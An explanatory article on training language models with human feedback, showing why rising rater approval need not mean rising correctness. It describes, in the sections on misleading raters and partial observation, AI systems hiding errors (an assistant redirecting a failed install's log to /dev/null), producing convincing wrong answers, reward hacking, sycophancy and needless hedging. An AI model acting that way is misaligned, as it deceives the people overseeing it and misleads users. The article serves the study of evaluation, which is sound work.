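# Training on human approval and evaluating with the same kind of human raters

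## How is a model trained on human approval, and what does its approval rate measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. A language model is first trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. At that stage, it may follow a question with scraps of a web page instead of an answer. Developers want it to answer well, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect people's judgments of answers and train the model on those. The method became widely known with ChatGPT.

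Developers often use human raters again to check whether the training worked. If these raters have the same time, knowledge and information as the people whose judgments trained the model, they will tend to overlook the same mistakes. Higher ratings may then mean that the answers improved, or that their mistakes became harder to notice.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and first taught it to answer by having it imitate demonstrations that contractors had written. They then applied the three steps that make up RLHF.

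**Raters compare outputs.** The reward model's training data contained about 33,000 prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

**A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices.** The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives a forecast of what a rater would choose:

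P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores, the forecast is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over the raters' actual choices, which penalises a confident wrong forecast much more than a wrong forecast close to 50%.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score has no natural zero and no level at which an answer counts as right. The comparisons don't set such a level either, because the rater picks an answer even when all of them are wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in this kind of data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives.

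**The policy learns to score well.** "Policy" is the name for the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. It produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No rater has labelled these answers; the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here came without any human labels. What the algorithm maximises, apart from an optional term that preserves older skills, is

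r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_start the model before this step. The subtracted term grows when the policy gives an answer much more probability than the starting model did. It keeps the policy from wandering off into text that happens to fool the reward model, and β sets how tight the leash is. (What happens as the algorithm pushes harder on r is a matter for the mathematics of optimisation, which comes later.)

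One variant, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that almost everything said about the raters' role also applies to such methods. RLHF is also no longer all that developers do after the first training. Lambert describes it as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Language models now supply much of the feedback too, at less than a cent per judgment compared with a dollar or more for a human one, though Lambert says they have not replaced human data.

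### What developers want, what raters say and what training rewards

The word "reward" refers to three different quantities in this process. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol.

- R* is what the developers truly want, for instance that a program be correct. To establish it takes a full set of tests or the agreement of experts without a time limit, so it is usually too expensive to use at scale.
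- R-human is the verdict that an actual person gives, usually alone and under time pressure.
- R-train is the score that the training maximises, usually the reward model's output. It is a cheap automatic stand-in for R-human.

R-train and R-human differ because a reward model only approximates the people it imitates. Lambert mentions policies that learned to repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because a quirk of the reward model gave those outputs high scores. Anyone who looks at such an answer will reject it, so a developer can discover this gap fairly easily by showing some outputs to people.

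On ordinary answers the gap can be small. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, and those of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time. Training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did.

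*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap between R-human and R* with an assistant that tries to install software for a user. The installation fails in both versions of the example. In one, the log shows the error message. In the other, the assistant has redirected the message to /dev/null, where Unix systems discard unwanted output. A rater who sees only the logs, and takes a log without errors as a good sign, prefers the second version. A reward model that predicts this preference has accurately learned the rater's mistaken judgment.

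Lang and colleagues prove a formal version of this. G is the true value of a course of action, and G_obs is the human's estimate of that value from what is visible. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G). If a failed installation is worth 0 but looks to be worth 5, the error is 5. They show that when what the human sees follows deterministically from what happened, standard RLHF with unlimited comparison data favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. Collecting more comparisons from the same people can therefore close the gap between R-train and R-human without narrowing the gap between R-human and R*. The proof assumes that raters choose by the σ formula above, applied to their estimates. Real people don't follow the formula so exactly, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic.

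Wen and colleagues measured both gaps for computer programs. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built R-train by hand. In a pilot study, their raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The team therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34. The training reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts. Passing the two simplest tests therefore predicted a rater's verdict somewhat better than true correctness did.

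All this assumes that R* exists apart from what people say, and sometimes it doesn't. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president with a choice between two poems about a goldfish. Coyne makes a finer distinction, based on the role raters play. They can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide the matter as representatives of the public. If a representative group has the authority to settle how a chatbot should talk, its verdict is close to being the target itself, so little gap remains between R* and what the raters say. If the question is whether a proof holds, the raters only provide evidence and can be mistaken.

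Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings on matters of taste and value express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. This is a reason to doubt R-human even where no answer key exists, but the case for separating approval from correctness is clearest in tasks that have a right answer.

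### What makes two groups of raters the same kind

"Human approval" always means the approval of particular people under particular conditions. A rater pool is a group of raters described by their expertise, the time they have, the information they see, their instructions and their pay. Real pools differ widely on all five.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers about long passages, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students to judge programs. The first group had three minutes per answer, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need perhaps 15 minutes to read. The second group had ten minutes per program. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from curated comparisons, each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes.

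Raters also differ in the information and instructions they receive. The readers in the study by Wen and colleagues could consult the passage, and the programmers could run the code on their own tests. The InstructGPT raters saw only the text of the prompt and the answers, without the context in which a customer had written the prompt. The 3,603 raters in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". That instruction makes sense for learning what people like, but little sense for learning what is true.

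Pay affects how carefully people check answers. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They paid their programmers $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Few commercial projects could pay by accuracy this way, because they would already need to know the right answers. *Skywork* puts the cost of each comparison at $0.10 to $0.70.

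Two pools of raters are of the same kind when they match on the features that decide which errors a rater can catch, even if no individual is in both. Ouyang and colleagues brought in a separate set of raters who had produced none of the training data. They found these raters through the same vendors and did not give them the screening test that the original raters had passed, so the new pool was of much the same kind as the original.

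The same paper also shows how one feature can change while the others stay the same. Raters had to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Such an instruction changes what raters attend to and may well help them find more falsehoods, but they can only mark down the falsehoods they recognise. Whether two raters are of the same kind also depends on the type of error. For example, a pharmacist and a history teacher are interchangeable as judges of spelling but not of drug doses.

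Judging a trained model with raters who share the limits of those whose feedback trained it is called same-pool evaluation.

### Four rates from one set of verdicts

Suppose raters have approved or rejected each of N answers, and an answer key shows which are correct. Every answer falls into one of four groups: correct and approved (a), correct and rejected (b), wrong and approved (c), or wrong and rejected (d). Four rates can be calculated from the sizes of these groups.

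- Approval rate = (a + c) / N
- Correctness = (a + b) / N
- Rater error rate = (b + c) / N
- False positive rate = c / (c + d)

The rater error rate counts both wrong answers that raters approve and correct answers that they reject. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Both rates are needed because a rater who rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero but would still be useless.

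A hypothetical model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Before RLHF, raters approve 80 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. After RLHF, the model still gives 100 of each, but raters approve 80 of the correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which training improved the answers and raters were as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones as before.

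| | Before training | After training | If the answers had improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Correct, rejected | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong, approved | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong, rejected | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| **Approval rate** | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| **Correctness** | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| **Rater error rate** | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 60% | 40% |

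The approval rate rises from 60% to 70% in both cases, so a report that gave only this rate would present both as progress. In the middle column, all 20 additional approvals went to wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that were correct fell from 67% before training (80 of 120) to 57% afterwards (80 of 140). In the last column, that share rose to 86%.

Approval could also reach 70% in a third way. If training had made the correct answers easier to follow, raters might have approved all 100 of them along with the same 40 wrong ones. Correctness would again have stayed at 50%, but the rater error rate would have fallen to 20%. Rising approval with flat correctness is therefore not enough to show that raters are being fooled. An evaluation also has to measure how often they approve wrong answers.

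Wen and colleagues measured all four rates with human raters before and after RLHF. They asked raters for a confidence level on a five-step scale and counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counts as a rejection. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate over all wrong answers would rise if training fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, even if no single answer became more deceptive. Their printed formulas for the two error measures have R-train where they mean R-human.

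The approval rate is the only one of the four that a developer can calculate from the raters' verdicts alone. The other three require the answer key, so Wen and colleagues chose tasks that came with one. They write that for the many developers who treat human ratings as the final measure, "the improvement you see might not be real."

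## What can a test with new raters of the same kind detect?

A policy may have learned to please the particular people who supplied its training data. A developer who has only approval rates can check for this by hiring other people to rate the policy's outputs. Several well-known RLHF projects ran this test or a similar one, and their reports show which faults it can detect.

### The held-out raters of InstructGPT

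Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The same contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and carried out the main evaluations. To select them, the researchers checked whether candidates flagged the same texts as sensitive and ranked answers in the same order as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. The original pool therefore consisted of people who already tended to agree with OpenAI's researchers.

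The training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Held-out raters, a separate group hired without a screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models were not simply overfitting to the training raters by learning quirks that other people don't share. They call the experiment preliminary, but its result fits their other finding that a reward model predicts the choices of raters it wasn't trained on almost as well as those of raters it was trained on.

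The held-out raters also agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because raters can also agree when they overlook the same things. In the study by Wen and colleagues, two raters' verdicts on a program correlated more strongly with each other than with the program's correctness.

A test with new raters of the same kind was poorly suited to detecting InstructGPT's excessive hedging. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging arose partly because they told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned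 from those ratings to favor hedged answers. New raters with the same instructions would have the same reason to approve of hedging. The researchers noticed the habit by using the model themselves.

The team also generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This avoids uninformed verdicts, but the approval rate then covers only the questions such raters feel able to judge.

### Faults in the reward model

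Even the original raters can see some faults. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained several policies with different values of β to find out how hard they could push a policy towards a high reward before the reward model's scores became useless. β is the coefficient that keeps a policy close to its starting point. They then asked raters to compare the results with summaries the posts' authors had written.

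Raters liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation increased, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked summaries less the higher the model scored them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the same project, reports that the summaries were best when their predicted reward was about equal to the 99th percentile for human-written summaries.

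The curve plots raters' preference against how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_start) over the policy's own outputs. The project's two final policies had moved 14 and 18 units, while one over-optimised policy had moved 250. That policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other published summaries follow much the same template and often end in "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that they still convey the rough gist of each post, but a reader needs no expertise to see that they are bad.

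The raters who rejected these summaries came from the pool whose choices had trained the reward model. They could detect the fault just by looking at the outputs, because the mistake was in the reward model's imitation of the raters, not in the raters' judgment.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for the same fault without collecting extra verdicts. They split their comparison data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher average, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit features peculiar to that model. Larger reward models were more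 robust to this. But both halves of the data came from the same pool of raters. If those raters overlook some kind of error, neither reward model learns to penalize it, and a policy that makes more such errors can raise both scores.

A developer can also monitor training for problems without collecting more judgments of the answers. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, recommend tracking answer length, KL divergence and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. They found these quantities more informative about the stability of training than the reward, but none of them depends on whether an answer is true.

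### Faults that the whole pool shares

OpenAI had met a fault of this kind in an earlier summarisation project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes that project's models as "smart copiers", which largely copied text from the original. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the raters preferred copied summaries and often disagreed with the researchers. The raters thought the resulting summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A second batch of similar raters would presumably have approved of them too. The researchers noticed the mismatch because they judged the summaries by a different standard.

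Stiennon and colleagues responded by working closely with their raters, about 80 people hired by OpenAI. They gave the raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, raters had to write down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, because someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have brought out points that one of them had missed, but people who talk may also simply converge.

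A check from outside the rater pool sometimes supports the raters' judgments. For news articles, the raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary published with it. The researchers were surprised and examined the 20 strongest such preferences among 143 comparisons. In 13 of the 20, the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

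The effect of length is harder for new raters to detect. The raters tended to like longer summaries, and the policies learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal in that model, the figure dropped to about 65%. New raters with the same liking for length would still have preferred the larger model's summaries close to 70% of the time.

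A made-up example shows how these errors add up. Suppose a summary deserves 4 points out of 7. Everybody in the pool adds 1 point because it is long. The people who supplied the training data add another 0.5 because they happen to enjoy its chatty tone. The reward model adds 1 more because it mistakes a stock phrase for a sign of quality. The reward model's score is then 6.5, the original raters' score is 5.5 and the new raters' score is 5. Comparing these scores uncovers 1.5 points of error and leaves 1 point hidden. In symbols, rater i's rating of an answer y is

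rating_i(y) = q(y) + s(y) + u_i(y)

where q is the answer's real quality, s is the error that all raters of this kind make and u_i is the rater's own quirk. If the quirks average out across the pool, the mean rating from many new raters approaches q(y) + s(y). Hiring more of them gives a more precise estimate of that sum, but it does not separate q from s.

Much the same holds for yes-or-no verdicts. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem when discussing how to combine raters' verdicts on factual questions. If voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. But when each rater is more likely to miss an error than to spot it, adding raters makes the majority more likely to miss it too. If each has a 40% chance of spotting the error, a majority of a three-rater panel spots it 35% of the time,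 and a majority of an eleven-rater panel only 25%.

Stiennon and colleagues report a case between these extremes. Taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, agreement would have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, though it doesn't show which side was right.

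OpenAI tested a 2025 update to ChatGPT with both ordinary users and experts. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, users in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, preferred the new model, but expert testers said it "felt off". The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. An evaluation that relied only on ordinary users' preferences, such as the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which uses visitors' votes, would not have included the experts' objection.

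### When the raters' approval is the right measure

Judging a model with the same kind of people who trained it makes sense if the aim is to give those people what they prefer, because their approval measures that aim directly. A taste they all share is then part of the target, so s(y) in the formula above is no longer an error. If readers like longer summaries, for example, an expert who overruled them would be measuring something other than their preferences. Testing with new raters from the same group shows whether the policy suits the group or only the individuals who trained it.

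Ouyang and colleagues set out to show that RLHF can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, and they don't claim that their raters are the right group. Bai and colleagues likewise chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let their crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, interpret the words as they saw fit. They expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules.

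Whether the defence succeeds depends on which of Coyne's three roles (extension, evidence or authority) the raters fill. Evidence can be about either a community's views or the facts. The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies the distinction to a test with new raters.

| Raters' role | Example | What approval from new raters of the same kind establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Little by itself; the raters must agree with the designers |
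| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | What the community thinks, if the raters represent it |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Only as much as such raters can tell; shared errors remain |
| Authority to decide | Should a chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | The group's decision, if the raters are a representative sample |

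Coyne places InstructGPT and the summarisation project under extension. Ouyang and colleagues do write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, as well as other people's. On that reading, the most relevant check is how often raters agree with researchers. Approval from the held-out raters further shows that people OpenAI had not selected for agreeing with researchers also liked the answers.

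Establishing what the public wants would require a different pool of raters. The original raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. Coyne also warns against treating agreement between raters as a sign of quality when the aim is to represent a population, since a varied public is likely to disagree.

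Coyne reads Bai and colleagues' project as an example of the evidence role. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few whose work was very poor but did not filter the others by agreement, hoping for what it called the "wisdom of the crowd". These crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues urge caution about this result, because the conversations may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

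They did not focus on honesty in training, because they believed that other techniques might teach it better than human feedback alone. They also ran benchmarks with answer keys, and their larger models did better after RLHF on all of them except TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Approval and measured ability mostly rose together here, which they could establish only by using the answer keys.

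Most requests for a rating mix several of these roles. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A rater who picks the more helpful of two medical answers expresses a preference about tone and length, but also endorses the dose as correct. Coyne recommends collecting such judgments separately, with raters and checks suited to each. New raters of the same kind could then test whether people like the tone, while someone able to recognize a wrong dose checks the dose.

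## Why can training for approval favour errors that raters miss?

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was thinking of monetary policy, but the idea applies to any target. It is now known as Goodhart's law and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

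*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's commute. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed seems a good measure of success. But cars trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp like that, so ordinary traffic didn't show that average speed could rise without shortening commutes.

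Training on approval can increase approval without increasing correctness. Among a model's ordinary answers, the ones that raters approve may well be right more often than the ones they reject. But training makes approved kinds of answer more common, and these include errors that raters miss as well as correct answers. The effect on correctness depends on how much each kind increases.

### How training changes the mix of answers

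*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows exactly how much RLHF increases or decreases a trait in a model's answers. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but its theorem holds for any trait, including being wrong but convincing.

They start from the usual RLHF objective but write the coefficient of its KL penalty as 1/β, so a larger β now means a looser leash and harder optimisation. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

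average of r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_start)

The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π_start(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Written in terms of π*, the objective for any policy π is (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)) / β. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π*.

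Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by the average weight so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With β = 3, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by 1.35 if its reward is 0.1 higher, and by 8.2 if its reward is 0.7 higher.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the trait's frequency is the average of g · e^(βr) divided by Z. Subtracting the original frequency gives the theorem:

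change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with the trait carry more weight than average. For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's frequency before training, m₁ is the average weight of answers that have it and m₀ is the average weight of answers that don't.

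If the trait is "wrong but convincing", m₀ covers all the other answers, both correct and obviously bad. A convincing error can therefore become more common even if raters approve it less often than a correct answer, as long as its weight is greater than the average weight of the other answers.

When β is small, the change is roughly β · Cov(g, r), so the trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. When β is large, the highest rewards dominate the average weight, so a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

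A similar formula holds for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The change in frequency is then N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. This formula is exact for best-of-N, while the RLHF formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates because data and model capacity are limited.

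Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour errors. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. A larger N made the chosen answer more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the average score had favoured it, and more likely to correct the mistake on the others. Both results matched the direction predicted from the average scores, although those scores came from answers that the model had been instructed to write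 for or against the mistake.

A reward model that learns perfectly from raters also learns their biases. Suppose raters compare a wrong answer with a correct one and choose the wrong one with probability P. Shapira and colleagues show that, if raters choose by the σ formula, the average reward of the wrong answers minus that of the correct ones equals the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over such pairs. Wrong answers can have the lower average reward even if raters favour them in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for the correct answer can outweigh many slight preferences for the wrong one. For example, if raters choose the wrong answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.11, and weak optimisation favours the correct answers.

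### Case A: training removes the obvious mistakes

Two made-up cases show what the theorem implies for the rates a study might report. In both, β is 3 and the reward is the probability that a rater approves the answer. The reward model therefore predicts the raters' approval perfectly, so any harm comes from the raters' errors.

In the first case, half of the starting model's answers are correct. Another 30% are obviously wrong, and raters rarely approve them. The remaining 20% are convincingly wrong, and raters approve them almost as often as correct answers.

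| Kind of answer | Share before | Approval probability | Weight e^(3r) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.8 | 11.02 | 5.51 | 73% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Convincingly wrong | 20% | 0.7 | 8.17 | 1.63 | 22% |

The fifth column sums to Z = 7.55, and dividing each entry by Z gives the share after training. Approval rises from 57% to 74%, and correctness from 50% to 73%. Convincing errors also become slightly more common, because their weight of 8.17 is above the average of 7.55.

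After training, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters approve) rises from 34% to 58%, even though no individual wrong answer became more convincing. The rate rises because obvious errors fall from 60% of wrong answers to about 20%, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly the kind that raters miss.

With stronger optimisation (β = 10), correctness is 87% and convincing errors have fallen to 13% of all answers. But the false positive rate has risen to 70%, because almost all the remaining errors are convincing ones, which raters approve 70% of the time.

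Wen and colleagues counted only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This doesn't help here if every question has the same mix of answers. A wrong answer the model gave before training would still have a 34% chance of approval, and a wrong answer it gave to the same question after training would have a 58% chance.

### Case B: the model cannot know the answer

In the second case, the model lacks the information needed to answer the question but can still write an argument for one answer or another. At first, 40% of its arguments are polished and 60% are sloppy. Raters approve polished arguments with probability 0.7 and sloppy ones with probability 0.3. Half of each kind reach the right answer.

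Polished arguments have a weight of 8.17 and sloppy ones 2.46, so the polished share grows from 40% to 69%. Approval rises from 46% to 58%, but correctness stays at 50% because polished and sloppy arguments are equally likely to be correct.

| | Case A before | Case A after | Case B before | Case B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate** | 57% | 74% | 46% | 58% |
| **Correctness** | 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
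| **False positive rate** | 34% | 58% | 46% | 58% |
| **Rater error rate** | 27% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| **Wrong and approved, as a share of all answers** | 17% | 16% | 23% | 29% |

The false positive rate ends at 58% in both cases, but it rises twice as much in case A, where the model improved. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't by itself show that training made a model worse. The rater error rate also rises in case A. Raters don't get better at telling right from wrong in either case, but in case A there are far fewer wrong answers for them to mistake for right ones.

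The last row comes closer to the harm a user would suffer, since it counts every time somebody accepts a wrong answer. It falls slightly in case A and rises in case B. But it would also rise if raters became more willing to approve everything, as would the approval of correct answers. Correctness and the false positive rate need to be read together.

Case B also shows why raters aren't always to blame when correctness stays flat. In the formula, better raters would raise correctness on the questions they judged, because they would approve the right arguments and reject the wrong ones. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model has to apply what it learned to new questions. If no information available to the model distinguishes a right argument from a wrong one, it can't learn anything that would help it do so on new questions, however good its raters are. A model that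 has to answer questions about a passage without access to the relevant part faces much the same problem, and part of the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment is about this problem.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may miss an error because they lack time or skill, or because they cannot see the evidence of it. Lang and colleagues analyse the last case. In the full version of their software example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can either log any error openly or hide it.

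In their scoring, installing the drivers earns 1 point and a working CUDA installation earns another 10. A failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further h points because the user dislikes it. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater assumes that the assistant either never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. The rater gives the second explanation probability p_hide.

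Suppose the installation succeeds half of the time and h is 5. A policy that logs openly is then worth 3.5 points on average, and a policy that hides failures is worth 1. But to a trusting rater with a p_hide of 20%, an empty log suggests an expected loss of 2 points, while an open failure loses 5. The policy that hides failures appears to this rater to be worth 5 points, so RLHF favours it over the better policy.

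Training stops favouring hiding once raters are suspicious enough that p_hide exceeds 5/(5 + h), which is 50% in this example. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of simulated raters, the switch from hiding to open logging happened where the formula predicted.

But a rater's suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, so the assistant would do best to install the drivers and stop, for 1 point. A rater with a p_hide of 60% suspects that the silence conceals a failure and values this behaviour at −5 points. The rater correctly values trying the installation with open logging at −1 point. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that it should skip.

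The two failures correspond to two kinds of error in the rater's estimate. The overestimation error, max(0, G_obs − G), is how much better an outcome looks than it is, and the underestimation error, max(0, G − G_obs), is how much worse it looks. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does and compare the averages with those of a reference policy, the one that is truly best.

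- **Deceptive inflation** means that a policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the rater. The policy that hides failures is an example.
- **Overjustification** means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but is truly worse. The policy that attempts a hopeless installation to avoid suspicion is an example.

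Neither definition requires the system to intend to mislead anyone. Overjustification may leave the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In a second software example, an assistant adds a long log that the user doesn't want, because if it succeeded silently, the user might think it hadn't tried.

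They prove that when no policy both looks best and is truly best, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows, which can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

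The theorem makes the same assumptions as the result that RLHF favours the policy with the highest average G_obs: observations are deterministic, comparisons are unlimited, and raters choose by the σ formula, using estimates that average over whatever they can't see. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value and that raters' beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. If raters knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it, they would know how often it hides failures, and its apparent value would equal its true value. People who rate a model in training lack this knowledge because training keeps changing the model's behaviour.

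The theorem also compares the trained policy with the best possible policy, not with the model before training, so training may have made the model better or worse. The theorem applies only when some inferior behaviour looks better than the best behaviour available, which doesn't happen in either of the made-up cases above. In case A, correct answers have the highest approval, so the policy that looks best is also truly best. In case B, all arguments are right equally often, so no policy is truly better than another.

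### When approval training raises correctness

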